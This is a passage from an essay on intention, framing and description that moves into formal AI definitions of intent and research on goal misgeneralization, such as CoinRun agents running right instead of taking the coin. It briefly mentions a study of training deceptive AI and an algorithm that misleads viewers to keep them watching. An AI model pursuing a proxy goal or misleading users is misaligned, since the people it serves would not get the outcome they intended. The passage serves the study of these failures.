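If 600 people are at risk and 200 are saved, 400 die. Both groups therefore faced the same two programmes, but most of the first group chose the certain one and most of the second chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by saying that people avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses.

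The result conflicts with *invariance*, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman regarded invariance as an essential condition of rational choice. Most theories do not state it, because they treat an option as the same under any description.

Taken literally, the principle is too strong. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, and the thirsty man would choose the drink if it was described as "gin" but not if it was described as "petrol". Both were mistaken about the facts, but neither was irrational. A better principle would apply only when the person knows, or could easily work out, that the two descriptions fit the same option. It would apply to the people in the disease experiment, who could work this out by subtracting 200 from 600.

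Their choices may still have been more sensible than they look. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the first of the two certain programmes is better. He found no framing effect when he added "exactly". However, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect persisted when they removed the ambiguity in another way, so the ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

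Another defence is that a speaker's choice of words can carry information. A health official who talks about the people a programme will save may seem to be recommending it. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that listeners can reasonably draw such conclusions even when the descriptions are logically equivalent. If so, the listener is responding to evidence about what the speaker thinks.

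In Dietrich and List's model, the wording might change which properties are salient. The certain programme saves 200 people and lets 400 die, and each version of the question mentions only one of these. Schwarz objects that this explanation of framing effects requires us to treat "200 are saved" and "400 die" as different properties, although no outcome could have one without the other. The model does allow two properties to belong to exactly the same options. But this would only explain the choices, not make them reasonable. Someone for whom both facts were salient would have to give the programmes a single ranking that took account of both.

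The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects can be rational even in people who know that the descriptions refer to the same option. One of his examples in *Frame It Again* (2020) comes from Greek tragedy. Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

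Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational because each description draws attention to something that matters. "Following Artemis's will" highlights what Agamemnon owes to the goddess and the army, and "murdering his daughter" what he owes to Iphigenia. If he thought of the sacrifice only as obedience, he would leave out the most important thing about it. This makes his case different from the disease problem, where anyone who knows that 200 of the 600 will live already knows that 400 will die.

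A critic can accept all this and still deny that Agamemnon has conflicting preferences. On this view, Agamemnon has a reason for the sacrifice and a reason against it, just as someone may want a coat because it is warm and not want it because it is expensive. He can describe the act as "obeying Artemis by killing my daughter" and then ask whether he prefers it to failing the fleet. Bermúdez could answer that no single description lets Agamemnon feel the full force of both reasons, so he has to move back and forth between descriptions. That is plausible as an account of how a person deliberates about a terrible choice.

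It is less convincing as a defence of the choice he makes. When Agamemnon must either sacrifice Iphigenia or spare her, he can no longer keep both preferences. He has a reason he can give to Iphigenia or the army if he has considered both descriptions carefully and decided that one matters more, but not if his decision depends on which description he heard last.

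## Which descriptions of an act count as intended

If people intend their acts only under some descriptions, it may seem that anyone can disown a harm by choosing a description that leaves it out. Agamemnon, for example, might think of sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia only as obeying Artemis, and then say that he never intended to kill her. That excuse is easy to reject because killing her is how he obeys, but other agents can find narrower descriptions that are harder to dismiss.

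### The man who was only doing his job

Anscombe considers a man at the pump who knows that the water is poisoned but has no wish to kill anybody. Asked why he is poisoning the household, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this is not the kind of answer that marks an act as intentional. The man does not deny knowing about the poisoning, but he gives no reason for it. By her test, he intentionally pumps the water but does not intentionally poison the household.

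She accepts this result, but she denies that he could bring it about just by saying so. Anscombe thinks it changes nothing if one of the conspirators mutters to himself as he pumps that he means only to earn his living. As Wiseman emphasises, she begins an enquiry into intention with "what a man actually does", and what the pumper does can show that his account is false. We can believe him if pumping is his usual work and he would have pumped in the same way had the water been clean. But we can't if the poisoner hired him specially to pump poisoned water, because that is then how he earns his money, even though he may want only the money.

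Anscombe also argues that no inner act could settle which descriptions of an act are intended. Suppose the man forms his intention by saying to himself, "I am only doing my job." He says this deliberately, so we can ask why. Perhaps he wants to avoid wondering whether he ought to warn the household. In that case he has an intention in saying it, and saying it did not create that intention. If a further inner act had to create it, we could ask the same question about that act.

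Even if we believe that the pumper didn't intend the deaths, we can blame him for them, because he knew that people would die and kept pumping.

### The closeness problem

In some moral theories, whether it is permissible to cause a harm depends partly on whether the harm is intended. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The good must also be great enough to justify the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

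The usual example compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill just as many civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine say the first raid is wrong and the second may be permissible, because only the terror bomber intends the deaths.

Philippa Foot described a case that makes this hard to apply, quoted at length in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993). A party of potholers lets a fat man lead the way out of a cave, and he gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the party has a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is outside, so if the others do nothing, they will drown and he will survive. Suppose they blow him up and say that they wanted only to blast him into small pieces, and that his death was a foreseen side effect.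 Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this as ridiculous, because his death is too close to what the potholers are aiming at. But she thought they would struggle to say how close is too close, a difficulty called the *closeness problem*.

In his lectures *Morality and Consequences* (1981), Jonathan Bennett tries to state exactly how the two bombers differ. Following Anscombe, he holds that what a person intends depends on which of his beliefs explain what he does. So he asks whether each bomber would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which other beliefs we suppose to be different:

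1. If no others are, the terror bomber still expects morale to collapse, and neither man calls off his raid.
2. If we also change every belief that the bomber's views about causes connect with the deaths, both men call it off. The tactical bomber thinks he can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, so if no civilians will die, he infers that the factory will survive.
3. If we change only his beliefs about what the deaths would lead to, the terror bomber calls off his raid and the tactical bomber does not.

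Only the third version separates them, and Bennett adopts it. But he finds that by this test, surprisingly, the terror bomber does not intend the civilians' deaths. Morale will collapse if the enemy *believes* that the civilians are dead, so the bomber needs their bodies to be "inoperative" only until the war is over. His plan would work just as well if they then came back to life, though he knows that they won't.

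Bennett first applies the same reasoning to a harmless example. A politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. He knows the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to flourish again from January. It seems natural to say that he intended only to disrupt the union for that month. The bomber's case has the same structure, but Bennett finds the same conclusion absurd there. He suspects that no clear account of what people intend as a means will match our judgements about both cases.

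Gilbert Harman suggested one limit on such fine distinctions. If a bomber has always thought of dying and seeming dead as one thing, we should not say that he intends one and not the other. Bennett agrees but thinks this helps little, because a bomber could draw the distinction as soon as somebody asked him about it.

### Answers to the closeness problem

William FitzPatrick's *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* describes two ways to defend the doctrine. One is to show that nobody can aim at the means in these cases without aiming at the harm. The other is to stop requiring that the agent aim at the harm itself.

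FitzPatrick's proposal is of the first sort and depends on whether the means *constitutes* the harm or causes it. Poison causes a later death, whereas being in small pieces is what a man's death consists in. The potholers who aim to blow him into small pieces therefore intend his death. But Foot gave them a second excuse, that they wanted "only to blast him out of the cave". Being outside a cave does not constitute being dead, so under this proposal they intend his death only if their intention includes how they get him out. The bomber's case is similar, because seeming dead does not constitute dying, though having one's body torn apart does.

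Even if blowing a man up and killing him are one act, as Anscombe and Davidson would say, it doesn't follow that someone who intends the first intends the second. The man who used Smith's pen performed one act and intended it under one description but not another. Bennett discusses Charles Fried's claim that shooting, stabbing or crushing people "just are harming" them. Bennett thinks this is false if it is a claim about what the words mean. If it means that the shooting and the harming are one act, it doesn't show that someone who intends to shoot a person also intends to harm them.

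In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Alexander Pruss gives a simpler answer for the bomber. The bomber makes the civilians seem dead by making them dead, so their deaths are part of his plan. That seems right about any bomber who thinks, "I'll kill them, and then the enemy will give up." Bennett's more calculating bomber could reply that he plans only to make their bodies inoperative for the rest of the war, and that his plan doesn't require them to stay that way afterwards. Pruss accepts that his answer does not cover every case. One harder case is someone who shoots a zookeeper under the description "the first mammal".

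Answers of this kind may also count too much as intended. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), Jeff McMahan considers a man who uses a flame-thrower to stop an attacker, knowing that the flames will kill the attacker. Some defenders of the doctrine want to say that the man intends only to incapacitate the attacker. But he incapacitates the attacker by killing him. If a connection this close makes the bomber intend the civilians' deaths, it seems to make this man intend the attacker's death too.

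In 1989, Warren Quinn asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. The terror bomber does this to the civilians, and the potholers do it to the man in the cave. The tactical bomber does not, since the civilians near the factory are no use to him. Quinn could therefore condemn the first two without deciding whether anyone intended a death.

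Fischer and his co-authors think Quinn's view faces a new form of the closeness problem. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, so he gets Sam to leave with a false story about music at a coffeehouse. While Sam is driving there, a drunk driver hits his car and kills him. Jack involved Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam died of it, yet Jack is nothing like a terror bomber. Quinn could require that the harm come from the very aspect of events that served the agent. That would exclude Jack's act, because he needed Sam out of the library, not on that road. But it would also exclude the bomber's act, because the bomber needed the civilians only to seem dead.

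The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different difficulty for Quinn's account. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends uses his own body, so on this account he harms himself directly, but defenders of the doctrine of double effect usually cite him as someone who only foresees his own death.

Bennett prefers to give up the moral distinction between the terror bomber and the tactical bomber. He says that each follows, for as long as it suits him, a path that he knows will lead to the deaths, and he cannot see why it should matter that one path forks off towards a factory at the end. On this view, if the potholers and the terror bomber act wrongly, it is because they kill innocent people without sufficient justification, however they describe what they intended. The drawback is that the tactical bomber needs as strong a justification as the terror bomber.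 In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) dated the end of the consensus that intention affects permissibility to about forty years earlier.

Research by Joshua Knobe gives another reason for doubt, because it suggests that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many of us would be more inclined to say that he intended the workman's death than if he had been saving five people, although the death doesn't help his plan in either case. If our moral verdicts shape our judgements about intention in this way, those judgements can't independently support the verdicts.

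The dispute is still open. Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem* (2021) defends the doctrine, while Lee's *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* (2025) combines two existing versions of the objection into a dilemma that he considers unsolved. Bennett seems to be right about his own bomber, since a man who really would not care if his victims revived after the war is guided by "seeming dead", strange as that is. But this is a weak excuse, as "I was only doing my job" is, because he has to answer for what he knowingly did as well as for what he was after.

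### Relevant descriptions and Kant's maxims

Anscombe raised a related problem for Immanuel Kant in her 1958 paper "Modern Moral Philosophy". Kant held that people should act only on a *maxim*, roughly a personal rule of action, that they could will to be a universal law. Anscombe objected that this test is useless unless we specify which descriptions of an act are relevant to its maxim.

Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. Described as "getting money by a false promise", his act fails Kant's test, because if everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not get money by making one. But his act may also fit the description "getting money by a false promise made on a fair day to a lender in a green hat". Under that description it passes, because even if everyone followed that rule, it would apply so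 rarely that lenders would go on trusting borrowers.

Onora O'Neill replied in *Acting on Principle* (1975) that Kant's test applies to the maxim the agent acts on, not to every true description of the act. The borrower would have told the same lie to a lender in a brown hat, so the hat is not part of his maxim. In later work she described maxims as underlying principles that guide more specific intentions. A host who offers a visitor coffee may be acting on the principle of making visitors welcome, and would have offered something else if the visitor had not wanted coffee.

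This rules out artificial descriptions like the one about the hat, but it helps less when a narrow description really does guide the agent. The pumper could give his maxim as "do the job I am paid for", which everyone could follow. O'Neill could answer that the pumper's underlying principle is to do his job *whoever it kills*, which nobody who drinks water could want everyone to follow. This is plausible if he knows about the poison and keeps pumping. But the poison plays no part in his reason for pumping, so we would be adding it to his maxim because it matters morally, not because he acted on it.

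### Definitions of intent for artificial agents

Some AI researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to machines. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still have started the fire if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. This test supposes that the outcome will happen regardless, whereas Bennett asked what the agent would do if the harm were not going to happen.

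The formal version uses a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. One variable is the agent's decision, and others give its utility. The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing, and a *setting* fixes everything that is left to chance. The agent intentionally causes certain outcomes in a setting if they belong to a set of outcomes Y for which some alternative policy π′ satisfies

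E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it in the settings W]

Here E[U] is expected total utility, and W contains the settings in which each outcome is fixed, including the present setting for the outcomes in question. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy, and the right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y without having to bring them about. No smaller choice of Y or W may satisfy the inequality.

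The set Y can contain several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Together they explain the gift, so she intends all three. She also gets a newsletter, but she does not intend this outcome, because the inequality holds without it. The paper proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path in the model from the agent's decision to its utility.

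*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) had proposed a similar definition in two steps. The first step identifies the variables that the agent intends to affect, by holding them fixed and checking whether another action becomes at least as good. Under the second step, the agent intends those variables to take the best values it thinks possible. This explains why a surgeon who performs a risky operation intends the patient to live, even if the patient dies.

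Ward and colleagues object that the best possible outcome may be one the agent can't influence. Suppose a recommendation algorithm does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make that happen. The algorithm intends this outcome under the 2018 definition but not under the newer one, under which an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes in its own model of the world.

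Both definitions also depend on which alternatives we compare with the agent's choice. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

### The bomber in a causal model

Suppose Bennett's bomber gains 10 units of utility if enemy morale collapses and loses 1 for the trouble of the raid. The outcome of each act is certain, so we can ignore the settings. Bombing is then worth 9 to him, and staying at home is worth 0.

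Suppose first that "dead" and "seem dead" are separate effects of the bomb, and that morale depends only on the second. If the civilians were going to seem dead anyway, staying at home would be worth 10, so he intends them to seem dead. If they were going to die without seeming dead, staying at home would still be worth 0. Fixing both outcomes would also make staying at home worth 10, but seeming dead is enough by itself, so the smallest set leaves out the deaths and he does not intend them.

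Now we replace the two variables with one, "dead", on which morale depends. If the deaths were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 10, so the bomber does intend them. He and the raid are the same as before, and only the modeller's list of variables has changed.

Keeping the variables separate doesn't always help him. If Pruss is right that the civilians seem dead because they are dead, the modeller should make "seem dead" depend on "dead", so that guaranteeing the deaths also guarantees the appearance.

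| How the modeller treats the deaths | Value of bombing | Value of staying at home if the deaths are guaranteed | Does he intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dead" and "seem dead" are separate effects of the bomb | 9 | 0 | No |
| "Seem dead" depends on "dead" | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| "Dead" covers both | 9 | 10 | Yes |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the same thing in a trolley case. Someone pulls a lever that sends a trolley round a loop, where it hits one man and so stops before it reaches five others. If "hit" and "dies" are separate variables, the person at the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him, whereas if a single variable covers both, that person intends to kill him. They suggest that a single variable suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is close to Harman's suggestion, and it oddly implies that a bomber who had read Bennett might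 not intend the deaths, while a less reflective bomber on the same raid would.

However, Ward and colleagues' main definition limits which variables the modeller can choose, because the model has to represent the agent's own beliefs. In an old example they use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. An accurate model of the world would have one variable for the death, but a model of Louis's beliefs needs two, because he, like Oedipus, did not know whom he was killing.

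If an agent represents its situation in a definite way, there is a right answer about which variables to use. The definition cannot supply that answer, so we have to find it before we can apply the definition. Ward and colleagues accept that judging a real system's intentions requires the observer's causal model to match the system's own. They also give a version of the definition based on behaviour, but anyone using it still has to decide which outcomes to treat as separate.

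The law avoids some of these difficulties by distinguishing *direct* intent, which requires that the agent want the result, from *indirect* intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. A man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Hal Ashton's criteria for a definition of intent suitable for algorithms include indirect intent, but the definition of Ward and colleagues covers only direct intent. Adding indirect intent would count Bennett's bomber as intending the deaths however we chose the variables for them. But it would also count the tactical bomber as intending the deaths he causes, although the doctrine of double effect was supposed to distinguish him from Bennett's bomber.

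Later work has not settled on one definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) measures intention by degree. Its "intention quotient" depends, roughly, on how close an agent comes to doing everything it could to bring an event about. This score is useful for judging whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian was trying to avoid the collision. But two events that always happen together must get the same score, so it could not distinguish the deaths from the appearance of death, or the tactical bomber's destruction of the factory from the killing of the civilians beside it.

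*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts instead from a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. On his account, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't explicitly require planning, so the paper considers whether it could fit a system that has learned by trial and error which actions earn rewards but has no model of how they do so. The reward might stand in for the want, but the paper concedes that what the system has learned may not qualify as a "belief".

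*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's designers. The paper counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This avoids the question of what the algorithm itself represents, but designers can describe their aims narrowly too. A company might say that it built its algorithm to keep people watching and not to mislead them, even if it knew that the algorithm would keep them watching by misleading them.

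## When training fits more than one description of the goal

The warehouse robot could learn to respond to red tape instead of damage because the two always appeared together in training. Systems that learn from rewards can go wrong in the same way, even if the designer has described the goal correctly.

### How reward shapes a policy

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its policy is usually a neural network that takes in the present situation, such as the pixels of a video game, and gives a probability for each available action. Training repeats four steps many times:

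1. The system acts in a batch of cases, picking actions according to its current probabilities.
2. A reward function assigns a number to what happens.
3. The training algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it expected. In many systems the expectation comes from a *critic*, a second part of the network that learns to predict reward. The part that chooses actions is the *actor*.
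4. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly, so that actions that did better than expected become more probable in such situations and the others less probable.

The designer's description of the goal plays no part in these steps. The algorithm uses only the situations the system met, the actions it took and the numbers it received. The same is true of language models. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives the usual objective for training them by reinforcement as

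J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a prompt drawn from the training set, y is the model's response, and R is the reward. The average covers only training prompts, so a prompt that doesn't appear in training has no effect on it.

Suppose two designers have different goals, but their reward functions agree on everything that happens in training. If they start with the same network and the same random choices, every adjustment will be the same, and they will end up with identical networks. These networks will do something definite in new cases, because adjusting the weights for one case also changes what a network does in others. But where the designers' goals conflict, they can't both get what they wanted.

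### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent playing it gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. In the standard training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a rule that rewarded reaching that end with 10 would give the same results unless the coin were moved. An agent that finishes 950 of 1,000 training levels gets 9,500 under either rule.

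| Where the coin is | What the agent does | Reward for "get the coin" | Reward for "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | Runs to the end | 10 | 10 |
| Right-hand end | Hits a monster | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | Jumps over the coin and runs to the end | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | Takes the coin, which ends the game | 10 | 0 |

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of the first kind and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Getting stuck or running into monsters would have been a failure of ability instead. The reward function matched the intended goal, since it gave reward only for getting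 the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the example to show that goal misgeneralization can happen even when designers specify the goal perfectly.

"Go right" is also only one description of what the agents were doing. In training the coin lay next to a wall, so they might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall, much as we could test Schwarz's coffee drinker by changing the colour of the cups. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The critic, however, gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, and adding or removing a coin made no discernible difference. The agent's behaviour and the critic's scores therefore fitted different descriptions of the goal, neither of which was the one the designers intended.

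When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins anywhere in it. The 100,000 levels had not been enough because none of them separated the two goals.

### Making the exceptions count

Exceptions can still be too rare to help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there while doing badly at the right one. Suppose a mouse can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze by finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of mazes. The other 1% are the distinguishing levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most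 1 in each of these, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this mouse.

This argument shows only that the error is possible, but the error did occur in the experiments. With standard training, agents in two of three maze games pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, the figure was about 1%.

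Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels where the agent has the most *regret*, which is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. The mouse that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so an algorithm that selects for high regret will choose more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the smallest possible is also within that margin of the best achievable reward on any mixture of levels it is later given.

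Current methods only approximate this ideal. When 1% of the corner mazes were distinguishing, every regret-based method trained mice that went to the cheese, while standard training did not. But in a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than standard training. That method estimated the best achievable reward from the agent's past scores, and the agent had rarely scored well on the unusual levels.

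The method also works only if someone can produce cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and can reward the right behaviour in them. This is easy in the cheese example, but much harder if the two goals are "give correct answers" and "give answers that look correct to an expert", because a useful test case must be one the expert gets wrong.

Another approach is to let the agent ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and let a second agent, which had trained with moved coins, take over whenever the first was uncertain. This improved the results, but less than asking for help at random times did. When the first agent asked because it was uncertain, it was mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

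Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. They trained another system to decide when to call for help. When this system was given the screen image, it called 11.4% of the time if a coin was in view and never if there wasn't one. When it was given only the agent's internal state, it called less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). If they are right, the agent had no feature that would have let it aim at the coin. It remains an open question whether a system can have a goal more specific than any feature it represents.

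The evidence about CoinRun agents in general is less clear. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the moved coin somewhat less often than agents would miss an invisible one. But the coin may not have attracted them, since *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a standard agent's small advantage over a baseline could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

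Designers who can't remove an ambiguity may still be able to predict how a system will resolve it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal and others had two, one after the other. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

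The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that their training had not required any particular choice between most of these objects. For each agent, a single score per object correctly predicted the agent's usual choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training often survived the second.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a value for the agent, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a certain level, and then stops. Suppose that level is 4, that every value starts at 0, and that all features are equally easy to learn. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

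| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "black" | Value of "cross" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, the agent already values crosses at 2 when the second stage starts. The value of a red cross has to rise by only 2 to reach 4, and that increase is split equally between "red" and "cross". "Red" ends up at 1, half the value it would have had without the earlier training. "Black" keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The agent now values a black cross at 5 and a red cross at 4, so it will tend to choose the black one, even though its latest training rewarded only the red one.

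The full model also allows for the possibility that some features are easier to learn than others and that agents confuse features with one another. It describes each agent with ten numbers, while the agent's network has 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained in one stage, and it then did well at predicting the choices of agents trained in two stages.

The researchers tested only one kind of network on one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. The model also needs a list of features. The researchers had built every object in these mazes from a colour and a shape, so they knew what to list. Someone studying CoinRun would have had to think of listing "right" as well as "coin".

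### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Reward functions can also be ambiguous in a way that matters less. Two of them may assign different numbers and still make exactly the same policies best. The standard example is *potential-based shaping*, which changes a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The *potential* Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay.

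Suppose a robot is either in a hall or on its charging dock, and can stay or move at each step. R is 1 for every step that ends on the dock. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 on the dock and 0 in the hall.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| From hall to dock | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| Staying on the dock | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| From dock to hall | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Staying in the hall | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

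A robot on the dock does best by staying there under both R and R′, even though R seems to reward *being* on the dock and R′ to reward *arriving* there. Staying for good is worth 10 under R (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and 0 under R′. Going to the hall, coming straight back and then staying is worth 9 under R and −1 under R′, which is 1 less than staying for good in both cases.

This works because the potentials cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ for the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does. The penalty for leaving the dock is essential. Without it, a robot that got 10 for each arrival would do best by repeatedly leaving and returning. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the rule that added rewards must not reward going round in circles.

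*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping never changes which policies are best. It also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to keep the same policies best unless we know more about the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the result holds however the environment works and wherever the agent starts.

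If a robot does what is best under R, it also does what is best under R′, so we can predict what it will do without knowing which of them it has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that ambiguity about a reward is harmless when every candidate leads to the same result. But "get the coin" and "go right" lead to different results when the coin is moved.

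Shaping can still affect how a system learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that for some learning algorithms it has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. But *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which shaping made little difference to the final behavior of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Transformers whose reward depended on the final outcome behaved much like an ideal planner, even when the researchers added rewards very close to potential-based shaping. Those rewarded only for immediate progress behaved more like a planner that looks one step ahead.

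Other changes to a reward function are harmless in one environment but not in another. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that is blocked half the time. One reward function gives 5 for trying the shortcut, whether or not it is blocked, and another gives 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked. Both average 5, so they give the robot the same reason to try it. If the shortcut later becomes blocked nine times in ten, the averages are 5 and 1. Unlike R and R′, these two functions match only while the odds stay the same, just as the two goals in CoinRun matched only while the coin stayed where it was. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a reward function learned from data in one environment can be almost completely wrong in another.

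### Whether simplicity picks out the intended goal

An optimist could say that it hardly matters how many goals fit the training cases, because which one a network learns isn't random. A network's *inductive bias*, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, rules out most odd goals, such as getting the coin in CoinRun only until next Tuesday. It also explains why agents trained with coins in only a fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

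But Langosco and colleagues expect that in many cases the simplest goal will not be the intended one, because a substitute goal may use simpler features or offer more frequent signs of progress. "Go right" seems to have been easier to learn than "get the coin". They also trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. When they then gave it more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

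What counts as simple also depends on the network and on how it receives its input. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the task and found a different explanation. The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line using either one. A green line would look just like the yellow one from training to an agent that relied on the green grid, while an agent that relied on the red grid might not see the green line at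 all and would go for the yellow gem.

When researchers offered a green line and a yellow gem to 100 agents whose training differed only in its random starting point, many chose the line and others chose the gem. The same training could therefore produce agents that all navigated well but had different goals. Which grid an agent relied on explained a little over half of the variation in its apparent preference for colour. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

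Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, tended to follow shape. Their objects and network were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they count against any general rule that networks prefer colour or shape. Inductive bias determines what an agent will do when its training leaves the matter open. To rely on it to produce the behaviour we want, we would need to know which features a particular network learns easily, and even then two runs might differ.

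### Whether language models only need pointing at the goal

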